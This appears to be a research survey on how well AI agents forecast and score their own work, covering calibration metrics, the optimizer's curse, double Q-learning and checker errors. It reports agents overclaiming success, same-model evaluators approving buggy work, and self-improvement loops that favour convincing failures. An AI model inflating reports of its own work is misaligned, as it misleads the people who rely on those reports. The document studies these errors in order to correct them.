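# How reliable are AI agents' forecasts about their own work?

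## What agents forecast about themselves and how forecasts are scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions as well as writing. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks its next step. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, files and instructions. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* both define an agent as the model and its harness together.

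People who hand work to an agent want to know in advance whether it will succeed, how long it will take and what they will gain. The simplest way to find out is to ask the agent. Its answer is a self-generated forecast, an estimate of how its own task, plan or change will turn out. Often the same system, or another copy of the same model, also judges whether the forecast came true, which is called self-scoring. If the model overlooked something when it made the forecast, it may overlook it again when it checks the result, and its records will then make its forecasts look more accurate than they are.

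### The working loop

In simplified form, an agent that plans and checks its own work goes through six steps:

1. The model proposes one or more plans.
2. The model estimates how each plan would turn out. Here the system judges itself.
3. The model, or a rule in the harness, chooses a plan, usually the one with the best estimate.
4. The model acts: it edits files, runs programs, starts experiments.
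5. The model reports what it did and whether the task is complete. Here the system judges itself again.
6. Somebody or something scores the result, and with it the estimate. A test suite or a person brings in a judgment from outside. If the same model supplies the verdict, the system has judged itself three times.

Real systems skip or merge some of these. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) describes automated machine-learning research as a loop in which an agent proposes an idea, implements it, trains the resulting model, evaluates it and proposes the next idea. Most such agents run every candidate and keep what works. Some use a language model's estimates to choose which candidates to run in full, because agents can propose ideas faster than they can train models to test them.

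Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a task that shows most of the loop. It was one of 100 they drew from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. The task was to expose a new dark-mode policy in qutebrowser, a web browser. Before any code was written, an agent with read-only access explored the repository and put the chance of success at 45%. The biggest risk it named was that the change required the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath, and the agent had no reference to look it up in. In a loop with several candidate plans, a plan with a higher forecast would have been chosen instead at this point. In the experiment, the work went ahead regardless of the forecast, and a coding agent on the same model wrote a patch. Another agent on the same model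 then read the patch in place and put the chance of success at 82%, because the logic seemed sound.

The patch failed, which the researchers know because the benchmark includes tests. Work outside a benchmark often has no tests, and without them the process would have ended with the agent's 82% forecast.

Having one agent do the work and another grade it does not by itself end self-scoring. In an engineering post on long-running coding work, Anthropic described a harness with a planner that expands a short prompt into a specification, a generator that builds the application, and an evaluator that clicks through the running program and grades it. Before each stretch of work, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what "done" will mean. This is better than asking the generator to grade its own work, which it tended to rate highly. But in the first version all the roles ran on Claude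 Opus 4.5, and early evaluators would find a bug, decide it was minor and approve the work.

### Three kinds of forecast

The forecast researchers have studied most is a probability of success, and its meaning depends on when they ask for it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish in-advance confidence, which a model states before it attempts a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it states about finished work. In their multi-step experiment, they also asked the agent after every tool call whether it would succeed within its limit of 70 calls. An early forecast can help people avoid a doomed attempt, one made partway through can help them decide whether to step in, and one made at the end can help them decide whether to accept the work.

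Agents also forecast the time and resources a task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ask an agent how long it will take to complete a task. A process outside the agent's sandbox starts a timer when it delivers the task and stops it when the session ends, so the agent can look up the time but cannot change the recorded figure. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) study budgets for resources such as tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. At each step of a plan, the agent must give upper and lower bounds on what it still needs, and raise an alert when it is unlikely to finish.

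The last kind of forecast is how much a change will improve a result. Bansal and colleagues started from working machine-learning solutions and had models propose changes to them. One solution, a text classifier, had an error of 0.432, measured by log loss. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions, which lowered the error to 0.361. The forecasting model sees the code, the current score and the proposed change, and tries to predict the new score before anyone runs the training.

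Forecasts of quantities are scored with different formulas from yes-or-no forecasts, but both are checked for whether they have the right size and whether they put the cases in the right order. Bansal and colleagues fit a line to predicted changes against actual ones. They use its slope to check size, and a slope below 1 means that the model underestimates large changes. R², the share of variation in the predictions that the actual outcomes explain, measures how well the model separates better ideas from worse ones. The researchers note that under a simple Gaussian model, the idea the AI ranks highest delivers on average √R² of the gain of the best idea available, so an R² of 0.25 gives half the possible gain. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses mean absolute error for the size of a gain and Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, for the order.

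### Scoring a probability

For task *i* of *N*, *f* is the forecast probability of success, and *y* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Forecasts are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance of success do succeed. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. This measure can miss large errors, because forecasts that are too high on half the tasks and too low by the same amount on the other half give a difference of zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) addresses this by sorting forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, taking the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps. The result depends somewhat on the grouping. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara,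 2026) uses ten groups of equal width, from 0–10% to 90–100%, while other researchers use ten groups with equal numbers of forecasts.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate tasks that succeed from tasks that fail, regardless of the forecasts' average level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every forecast would not change AUROC.

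The Brier score takes in both qualities at once. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a handy reference point. The score also has a property that most home-made scores lack. Suppose a task's true chance of success is *p* and the forecaster states *f*. The expected penalty is

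$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The term *p*(1−*p*) reflects how uncertain the task is, and the forecaster can't change it. The other term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so the forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The absolute difference |*f* − *y*| lacks this property. With *p* = 0.35, an honest forecast of 35% gets an average penalty of 0.455, while a forecast of 0% gets only 0.35, so a system that learned from this score would learn to push its forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

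In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewing agents on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average forecast of 73% on tasks of which 35% succeeded. Suppose a forecaster says 73% for every task. The penalty is (0.73 − 1)² = 0.0729 on the 35% of tasks that succeed and 0.73² = 0.5329 on the 65% that fail, for a weighted average of 0.372. A forecaster who says 35% for every task has an average penalty of 0.35 × 0.65² + 0.65 × 0.35² = 0.228. The difference, 0.144, is the square of the first forecaster's overconfidence (0.73 − 0.35 = 0.38), as expected from the formula. Both forecasters have an AUROC of 0.5 because each gives the same forecast to successes and failures.

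Two more imaginary forecasters, facing tasks with the same success rate of 35%, complete the picture:

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% for every task | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.372 |
| 35% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.228 |
| 98% for every task that succeeds, 92% for every task that fails | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.550 |
| 60% for half of the tasks, 10% for the other half, with success rates to match | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.165 |

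The forecaster who says 98% or 92% has the worst Brier score in the table but ranks the tasks perfectly, giving 98% to every task that succeeds and 92% to every task that fails. Recalibration, which corrects probabilities with a rule fitted to earlier forecasts and their known outcomes, would fix these forecasts by moving 98% to about 100% and 92% to about 0%. It can't help the forecaster who always says 35%, because that forecast is the same for every task. That forecaster still has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that an agent's forecasts are useful.

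Varying forecasts in ways that don't track the outcomes also worsens the score. The forecasts in GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews varied from task to task, with an AUROC of 0.58. Their Brier score was 0.40, a little worse than a constant forecast of 73% would have scored.

Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on the decision. An agent picking the best of ten plans needs discrimination, and it does no harm if all ten estimates are 30 points too high. An agent deciding whether to start at all needs its estimated chance of success to be accurate. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid a dollar for a success and took a dollar for a failure. Such a contract loses 30 cents on average at a true success rate of 35%, but a model that believes its rate is 73% would expect to earn 46 cents.

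Anyone reporting an AUROC also needs to state what it compares. Hathidara points out that an agent's confidence during a task can correlate with success because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the episode is nearly over. To separate these effects, Hathidara computes one AUROC between tasks, another between attempts at the same task, and a stricter version that compares attempts at the same task only at the same step. An agent may score well between tasks just by recognising hard ones, which is useful for deciding what to delegate but doesn't show when an attempt at a manageable task is going wrong.

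### Where the outcome comes from

All of these measures assume the outcome, *y*, is already known. In an agent's loop, the most readily available source for *y* is the agent's own completion report.

A completion report describes the state of the work when the agent writes it, whereas a forecast describes a future state, so even an honest forecaster can be wrong. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight. That message is part of the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did. The outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For code, the equivalent check is usually to run tests. On SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of software repairs, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others. An agent is overclaiming when its report contradicts its own transcript.

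A probability that an agent gives after finishing falls between the two. The agent gave the 82% for the qutebrowser patch after completing the work, but it was still a forecast of the test results.

The same patch shows what happens when a report is used in place of the outcome. Scored against the tests (*y* = 0), the early forecast of 45% has a penalty of 0.45² = 0.20 and the late forecast of 82% has a penalty of 0.82² = 0.67, so the early forecast was much better. If there were no tests, and the harness treated 82% as a pass and recorded *y* = 1, the penalties would be 0.30 for the early forecast and 0.03 for the late one. The worse forecast would then have about one-ninth of the other's penalty, and a system that learned from this record would learn to be more confident. Averages can be misleading for the same reason. An agent that forecasts success on 73% of its tasks and afterwards reports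 success on 73% has a measured overconfidence of zero, even if it succeeded on only 35%.

### Origins

Psychologists studied forecasts of this kind in people long before there were AI agents. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which people are confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. The classic measurements come from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The researchers telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked for a completion date. The 33 who finished while records were kept had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Even their predictions for the case where everything went as badly as possible averaged 48.6 days. The forecasts were still informative, because predicted and actual times had a correlation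 of 0.77, meaning that students who named a later date tended to finish later.

In a follow-up on everyday tasks, students were on average 74.1% certain that they would finish their academic projects by the time they named, but they finished 37.1% of the projects by then. Buehler and colleagues attributed the optimism to what people focus on when they predict. When students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task and 7% were about past experience, so they neglected the base rate, the share of comparable tasks that succeed. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experience with their predictions.

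Buehler and colleagues used submission dates recorded by the course coordinator for the theses but relied on students' own reports for everyday tasks. They conceded that their precautions could not guarantee those reports were accurate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the agents they tested in 2026 mostly overestimated how long they would take, the opposite of the human bias.

The work on language models starts here with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters and is far behind any current agent, so its scores are out of date, but later researchers still use the paper's questions. One was P(True), the probability a model gives that an answer it has just produced is correct. Another was P(IK), for "I know", the probability a model gives, before trying a question, that it can answer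 it. To train models to estimate P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the target.

After training on trivia questions alone, the largest model separated the trivia it knew from the trivia it did not with an AUROC of 0.864. On a different task, supplying the last word of a passage, its AUROC fell to 0.606. Its Brier score on that task was 0.431, far worse than a constant forecast of 50% would get, because it gave nearly everything a low probability. When the training also included that task and others, its AUROC there rose to 0.853 and its Brier score improved to 0.108. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size were better at sorting answers into right and wrong when the answers came from smaller models, and that models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible.

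Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK), which concerned a single answer, to agents. Their measure, P(IS), is the probability that an agent running on a particular model will succeed at a task, given what the agent can see when asked. It covers a whole run of file edits, commands and tests, and a mistake at any step can make the run fail.

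## The statistical theory of forecasts that a system makes and scores itself

An agent's forecasts can be too high because it overestimates in general. Even when its estimates are right on average, its forecasts for the plans it carries out can be too high, because it picks the plan with the highest estimate. If the same model then scores the result, the error may never appear in the agent's records. Statisticians and decision analysts worked out most of the fairly simple arithmetic behind these effects long before language models existed.

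### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent compares several plans. Plan *j* has a true value μ*ⱼ*, such as the test score it would reach, and the agent's estimate of it is *Vⱼ* = μ*ⱼ* + ε*ⱼ*, where the error ε*ⱼ* averages zero. Each estimate is unbiased, so the estimate for a plan named in advance is correct on average. But the agent picks its plan after making the estimates, and it takes the one with the highest estimate. Let *J* be that plan, and let *k* be the plan with the highest true value.

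1. Plan *J* has the highest estimate, so *V_J* is always at least as large as *V_k*.
2. The same must then hold for their averages, so E[*V_J*] ≥ E[*V_k*].
3. Which plan is truly best doesn't depend on anyone's estimates, so the estimate of plan *k* is unbiased and E[*V_k*] = μ*_k*.
4. No plan is better than *k*, so the true value of the chosen plan is at most μ*_k*.

Together these give

$$E[V_J] \;\ge\; \mu_k \;\ge\; E[\mu_J]$$

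On average, the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the value of the best plan available, while the chosen plan's actual value is no higher than that of the best plan. A plan can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so the errors of top-ranked plans average more than zero even though the errors of all plans together average zero.

Harrison and March described the resulting disappointment in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). Smith and Winkler named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and proposed a Bayesian correction. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (2022), Vilkkumaa and Liesiö proved that the overestimate is greater than zero whenever there is some chance of choosing the wrong option, whatever the shape of the distributions.

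The overestimate grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the estimates have normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.74 with fifteen. The overestimate shrinks when the options differ a lot, because the best one then usually gets the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler simulated this for three options, and in 2007 they corrected an error that had made their figures considerably too low. With true values one standard deviation apart, the corrected average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22 in the original paper. With true values three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

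Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the decision may still be the right one given the information, and that the mistake is using the winning estimate as a prediction. He also considers decision trees, where someone chooses between options in many different situations and then averages over those situations to value the whole tree. Averaging normally removes random error, but here every branch contributes an estimate that won a comparison, so the errors tend to be in the same direction and the average keeps the bias. An agent has the same problem when it values a long plan by assuming it will make the best-looking choice at each decision point.

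### A worked example

Suppose the true values of an agent's candidate plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points of test score, and its estimates have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) adapts a formula for this situation from plant and animal breeding, where breeders also select on noisy measurements.

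The estimates vary partly because the plans differ (a variance of 10² = 100) and partly because of noise (15² = 225), so their standard deviation is √325 = 18.0 points. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of four plans appears 1.03 × 18.0 = 18.6 points better than the average plan. But true differences account for only 100/325, or 31%, of the variance in the estimates, so on average only the same fraction of that lead, 5.7 points, is real. With 16 plans, the factor of 1.03 rises to 1.77.

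| Points above the average plan | Choosing from 4 plans | Choosing from 16 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the best-looking plan | 18.6 | 31.9 |
| True value of the best-looking plan | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| True value of the best plan available | 10.3 | 17.7 |

Considering 16 plans instead of four improves the actual result by 4.1 points and the forecast result by 13.3. The wider search is therefore worthwhile, but it increases the forecast's overestimate from about 13 points to about 22.

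The table also agrees with the √R² rule that Bansal and colleagues apply to machine-learning ideas. Here R² is 0.31, and its square root, 0.55, matches the ratio of 5.7 to 10.3.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish between two quantities. The first is how far the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the chosen option, which is 12.9 points in the four-plan case. The second is regret, the value the decision-maker loses by not choosing the truly best option, which is 10.3 − 5.7 = 4.6 points. Regret depends only on which plan the agent picks, so a correction that lowers every estimate in proportion makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't change the regret.

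### Shrinking the estimates

The overestimate has a standard remedy, which is to pull each estimate toward the average of comparable plans before using it. With normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{v} = m + w\,(V - m), \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

where *m* is the average true value of such plans, *s* is the standard deviation of their true values and *e* is that of the estimation errors. In the example *w* is 0.31, so the agent would report that the best of its four plans is 0.31 × 18.6 = 5.7 points above average, which is what it will get on average. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give the general version: if the decision-maker replaces every estimate with its posterior mean, the expected true value given the estimate, and picks the highest, the expected disappointment is zero for any distribution.

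The value of *w* is the same for four plans as for 16, even though the overestimate is much larger with 16. The larger search produces a more extreme winning estimate, and shrinking that estimate by the same fraction removes more points.

When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which option is chosen. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö describe a set containing two types of options. For the first type, the true values have a standard deviation of 4 and the estimation errors a standard deviation of 1. For the second, the standard deviations are 1 and 10. The highest estimate will usually belong to the second type because its estimates vary more. Ignoring the small systematic biases in their example, an estimate of 5 for the first type shrinks to 4.7, while an estimate of 10 for the second shrinks to 0.1. An agent comparing routine fixes with ambitious rewrites that it can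 hardly evaluate is in a similar position, and without shrinkage it will tend to choose the rewrites.

Applying the formula requires knowing the average value of comparable plans, how much their true values vary and how noisy the estimates are. If the estimates also run high in general, that bias has to be subtracted first. These figures have to be estimated from earlier forecasts with known outcomes, and a record of only the plans that the agent carried out gives wrong estimates. In one simulation, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö set the average true value at 3 and the general bias at 0.2. An ordinary regression on the chosen options estimated them at 4.01 and 0.45. It attributed all of the disappointment to general overoptimism, which in fact caused 44% of it, while selection caused the rest. A method that also used the estimates of the rejected options put overoptimism's share at 49%.

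They then applied the method to 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the work cost $27.65 billion. They estimated that about 24% of the $2.77 billion overrun came from bids being too low in general and the rest came from selection. If the split were similar for an AI agent, telling it to be less optimistic would fix only a small part of the problem. An agent's harness can at least easily log the estimates for rejected plans, which few companies do for their own projects.

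A rough correction can still help. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) used the original results of 167 online experiments at Meta to predict the results when the company repeated them. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with using the original results unadjusted. A version that varied the amount of shrinkage between experiments reduced it by 21%.

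Mudd and colleagues also describe a case that ordinary shrinkage does not cover, in which a company tests one change many times and averages only the tests that passed. The company then needs a separate correction for the tests it discarded, whereas a correct prior is enough if it tests many different changes once each and keeps the ones that pass. A coding agent that reruns an unreliable test until it succeeds and then reports the success is an example of the first case.

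The same arithmetic shows when an agent should accept a change. Many self-improvement systems keep any change that scores better than the current version. Hu and Tang show that, if the measurement errors of different candidates are independent, this rule is right only when the average proposed change has no effect. Suppose the average proposal lowers the score by 5 points, with the same spread of 10 and noise of 15 as before. The best estimate of a change's true effect is then positive only if its measured gain exceeds 5 × 15²/10² = 11.25 points. Looking only at accepted changes makes the measurement error even larger. With noise of 15, a change that lowers the true score by 15 points will show a gain about one time in six, and the measurement will then be about 23 points too high on average.

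### Maximization bias in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, has had this problem for decades in an especially bad form, because its algorithms take a maximum over and over again. In Q-learning, one of the classic algorithms, the system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it adjusts this estimate toward the target

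$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. The algorithm values *s′* using its highest estimate for any action available there, as if it will take the best action next. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates causes the optimizer's curse. The overestimate then becomes part of *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is a candidate for the maximum when the algorithm updates the situation before *s*.

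Suppose every situation offers four actions, all worth nothing, each estimate carries fresh noise with a standard deviation of one point, and γ is 0.9. The highest of the four estimates is 1.03 points too high on average, so the first target is too high by 0.9 × 1.03 = 0.93 points. The next target starts from that error and is too high by 0.9 × (0.93 + 1.03) = 1.76 points. The error eventually levels off at about 9.3 points, about nine times the standard deviation of the noise.

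Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, traced the algorithm's very poor performance in some environments to these overestimates. His solution was to keep two sets of estimates, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, and to assign each new experience at random to one or the other. When the algorithm updates *Q*₁, it uses *Q*₁ to choose the next action and *Q*₂ to value it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s', a')\big)$$

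*Q*₁ and *Q*₂ swap roles for the other half of the updates. An action that *Q*₁ overrates by chance will still win the comparison, but *Q*₂ learned from different experiences, so there is no reason to expect it to overrate the same action.

In the example with four plans, a second, independent estimate of the chosen plan would average 5.7 points above the mean. That is correct for the chosen plan but too low for the best available plan, which averages 10.3 points above the mean. This is why van Hasselt's method sometimes underestimates values that the original algorithm overestimated. His method still converges to the best policy.

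Independence is hard to get in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) applied the idea to neural networks as Double DQN, in which the current network chooses the action and a second set of weights estimates its value. In the standard set-up, the second set is an older copy of the same network, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the result as only a partial solution. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses several networks with different starting points and separate training targets, because the method depends on their errors being only weakly correlated.

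If the errors of the two estimates are normally distributed, equally large and correlated at ρ, the second estimate of the chosen plan keeps a fraction ρ of the first one's overestimate. The 13-point overestimate disappears if ρ = 0, but about 9 points of it remain if ρ = 0.7. Asking another copy of the same language model for a second estimate of the chosen plan therefore helps, but how much depends on a correlation that usually nobody has measured.

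### Why search finds the errors of a learned model

The errors discussed so far are random noise. A learned model also makes systematic errors, which recur whenever it predicts the same kind of case. Even if its average error is very small, the model can be badly wrong about the option that a search returns. The average comes from typical cases, while a search goes through many options and keeps those with the highest predictions, including some that the model overrates. The model is more likely to overrate unusual options, because the training data had few similar cases to correct its predictions.

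*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example with a single dial that goes from 0 to 1. With illustrative numbers, the true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 as the dial goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 by the time the dial reaches 1. An analyst with unlimited, noise-free data from random dial settings fits a straight line through zero. This model is misspecified, meaning that no straight line can match the true shape. It still fits well, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.8 points out of 100. The line puts the best setting at 1, with a predicted outcome of 99.5, but the actual outcome there is 0.

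The usual safeguard is sample splitting, in which the analyst chooses a decision with one part of the data and evaluates it with another. It works well against noise, because the random errors in the two parts are unrelated. It doesn't help in the dial example, because fitting the second part of the data produces the same line, which again gives 99.5 for a setting of 1. Bastani and colleagues concede that a drop from 100 to 0 at the end of the scale is artificial, but argue that real problems have many more variables and therefore many more regions where a model can be wrong.

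More flexible models do not necessarily avoid this problem. They need regularization, which shrinks their estimates to keep them from fitting noise, and this introduces errors of its own. In the second example, one trait of a refugee predicts employment equally well in locations A and B, so it makes no difference who goes where. But nearly all the past refugees went to B, so the data give little evidence of whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. Because of regularization, the fitted model gives the trait half as much effect in A as in B. The model therefore predicts that people who score low on the trait would do better in A, and that sending them there would produce a gain. This gain does not exist, but with enough data, two separately trained models will predict almost exactly the same gain.

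To test whether this happens in more realistic conditions, Bastani and colleagues simulated a system for assigning refugees to 43 places in the United States, using characteristics reported in a 2018 study by Bansak and colleagues. A person's chance of employment depended on the person and on the place, but not on how well the two matched, and every place had a fixed number of slots. No assignment could therefore do better than a random one. The standard method still predicted that its assignments would raise employment by around 60%. Published studies of such systems have reported gains of 22% to 75%.

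This criticism doesn't show that the published gains were false. Bastani and colleagues sent it to the researchers concerned before releasing their paper, and Bansak and colleagues responded in 2026 with estimates that avoid the problem. These estimates use only the refugees who were placed where the new system would have put them, and weight each one by how unlikely that placement was. The method is unbiased because it relies on actual outcomes, but with 43 possible places, few refugees match, so the estimates are noisy.

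The faulty method is common. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers published in *Management Science* over ten years that estimated a model, used it to choose a decision and reported the improvement. All but two used a model's predictions to value the decision, and 35 used the same model that had chosen it. The most common justification was that the model was accurate, but the dial example shows that accuracy doesn't prevent the error.

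None of these were language models, but the argument applies to any learned predictor whose errors are systematic. An agent might use one copy of a model to choose a plan and another to predict the plan's success on fresh tasks. If both copies overrate the same kind of plan, the prediction will still be too high, just as fresh data did not correct the straight line's errors. Running the plan on fresh tasks and recording the real outcomes avoids this problem. Bastani and colleagues note that sample splitting does work for comparing a limited number of options, each applied to everyone, because a plain average of measured outcomes is unbiased.

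### When the forecast and the score share an error

Suppose an agent's true success rate is *p*, its average forecast is *p* + *b* and the success rate in its own records is *p* + *c*. The true overconfidence is *b*, but the records show an overconfidence of

$$(p + b) - (p + c) = b - c$$

If the two biases are equal, they cancel, and the forecasts appear perfectly calibrated whether *b* is 2 points or 40. Collecting more records makes the estimate of *b* − *c* more precise but still provides no information about *b*.

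The bias *c* comes from the checker's mistakes. A checker can wrongly accept failed work, and the share of failed work that it accepts is its false-pass rate. It can also wrongly reject good work, so it has a true-pass rate, the share of successful work that it accepts. The success rate in the records is then

$$\text{apparent success} = \text{true-pass rate} \times p \;+\; \text{false-pass rate} \times (1 - p)$$

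If an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks, and its checker accepts 97% of the good work and 60% of the failed work, its apparent success rate is 0.97 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.34 + 0.39 = 73%. A forecast of 73% would then look exactly right, although it is 38 points too high. The checker's acceptance rates are invented for illustration, but the 35% success rate and the 73% forecast are the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers' figures. A checker with these acceptance rates would therefore have hidden all of their overconfidence.

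An honest forecaster scores badly against such recorded outcomes. A forecaster who says 73% for every task gets a Brier score of 0.197, while one who correctly says 35% gets 0.341, so anyone who used the records to pick the better forecaster would pick the wrong one.

The checker's errors also distort measured progress. With these pass rates, raising the true success rate from 35% to 45% raises apparent success by only 3.7 points. If the true rate stays at 35% but the agent's failures become more convincing, so that the checker accepts 70% of them instead of 60%, apparent success rises by 6.5 points. A system that keeps whatever improves its own score will therefore sometimes favor more convincing failures over more frequent success.

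A recorded success rate is right only if the checker wrongly accepts as many failures as it wrongly rejects successes. At a true success rate of 35% and a true-pass rate of 97%, this requires a false-pass rate of about 1.6%. A very strict checker makes the recorded rate too low. If it never accepted failed work but rejected three in ten successes, the agent would appear to succeed 24.5% of the time, and a correct forecast of 35% would look overconfident. People can estimate both pass rates by independently auditing a sample of cases, then use them to correct the recorded rate.

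Adding more checkers removes the errors they make separately and leaves the ones they have in common. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates how quickly the benefit runs out. If *k* evaluators have biases that correlate at ρ, their average removes as much of that bias as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators would. For twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9, the answer is 1.1. The random noise in their average meanwhile falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so their verdicts become much more consistent while remaining almost as biased. The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and copies of one language model with different instructions might be more or less alike than that. Arbuzov's model does make clear that agreement among the copies is weak evidence that they are right.

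Shared error harms some decisions more than others. Arbuzov points out that a bias that raises every candidate's score by the same amount cannot change which candidate wins. A bias toward particular kinds of work does distort the ranking. If a model misreads a requirement, then writes both code and a test that fit the misreading, a plan based on that misreading will look better than a sound one at every stage, including the final test.

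### Errors that compound

A small overestimate in a single forecast may not matter much, but people also use such forecasts to project growth. Suppose an AI system improves its own software in repeated cycles and records a gain of 5% per cycle when the real gain is 2%. Selection alone could produce this gap. If the average proposed change has no effect and 40% of the variation in measured gains reflects real differences, changes with a measured gain of 5% deliver 2% on average.

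| Cycles | Expected performance (5% per cycle) | Actual performance (2% per cycle) | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 3% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 20 | 2.65 | 1.49 | 79% |

After 20 cycles, the system should have reached 2.65 times its original performance but has reached only 1.49 times. Doubling should take about 14 cycles but takes 35. If the system scores each cycle itself with the same bias, every forecast of a 5% gain will appear to have come true. The error shows up only when somebody compares the current version with the original on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes.

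The real gain can even be negative. Hu and Tang, who also tested such loops in practice, analyse a case in which every proposed change is slightly and equally harmful and the system measures each batch of candidates on a fresh set of tasks. The system will keep accepting changes whose measured gain is positive by chance. Suppose each change lowers true performance by 1 point, the measurement noise is 5 points and independent between candidates, and the system picks the best-looking of four candidates. It will then accept a change in about 89% of cycles and lose nearly 18 points over 20 cycles, while its log records every accepted change as an improvement. If the system reuses one set of tasks instead, the current version's lucky score makes it harder for later candidates to beat it, which can slow the decline.

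### When the theory predicts no overconfidence

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö note that with a single plan, where there is nothing to select, any average error has to come from the estimates themselves. The same is true if there are several plans but the forecasts do not affect which one the agent follows. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the coding agents went ahead whatever the forecast was, so the optimizer's curse between plans cannot explain why forecasts made before the work were too high. Selection bias is harder to rule out in reviews of finished patches. A coding agent normally stops when its patch looks right to it, which is a kind of selection, and a reviewer on the same model may find the patch convincing for the same mistaken reasons.

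Even when an agent chooses among several plans, the bias is negligible if one plan is far better than the others or the estimates are very accurate. Correcting for it can then make the estimate worse. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and found that the uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed greatly, while methods that evaluate the winner on separate data did best when the treatments were similar. If an agent has already shrunk its estimates correctly, shrinking them again would make it underconfident.

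Some safeguards, including double Q-learning and cross-validation, can make forecasts too low. Cross-validation repeatedly holds back part of the data, makes a decision with the rest and tests it on the held-back part. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) explain in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* that with only a few splits, each trial decision uses less data than the final one. This makes the trial decisions a little worse, so the final decision turns out better than the tests suggested.

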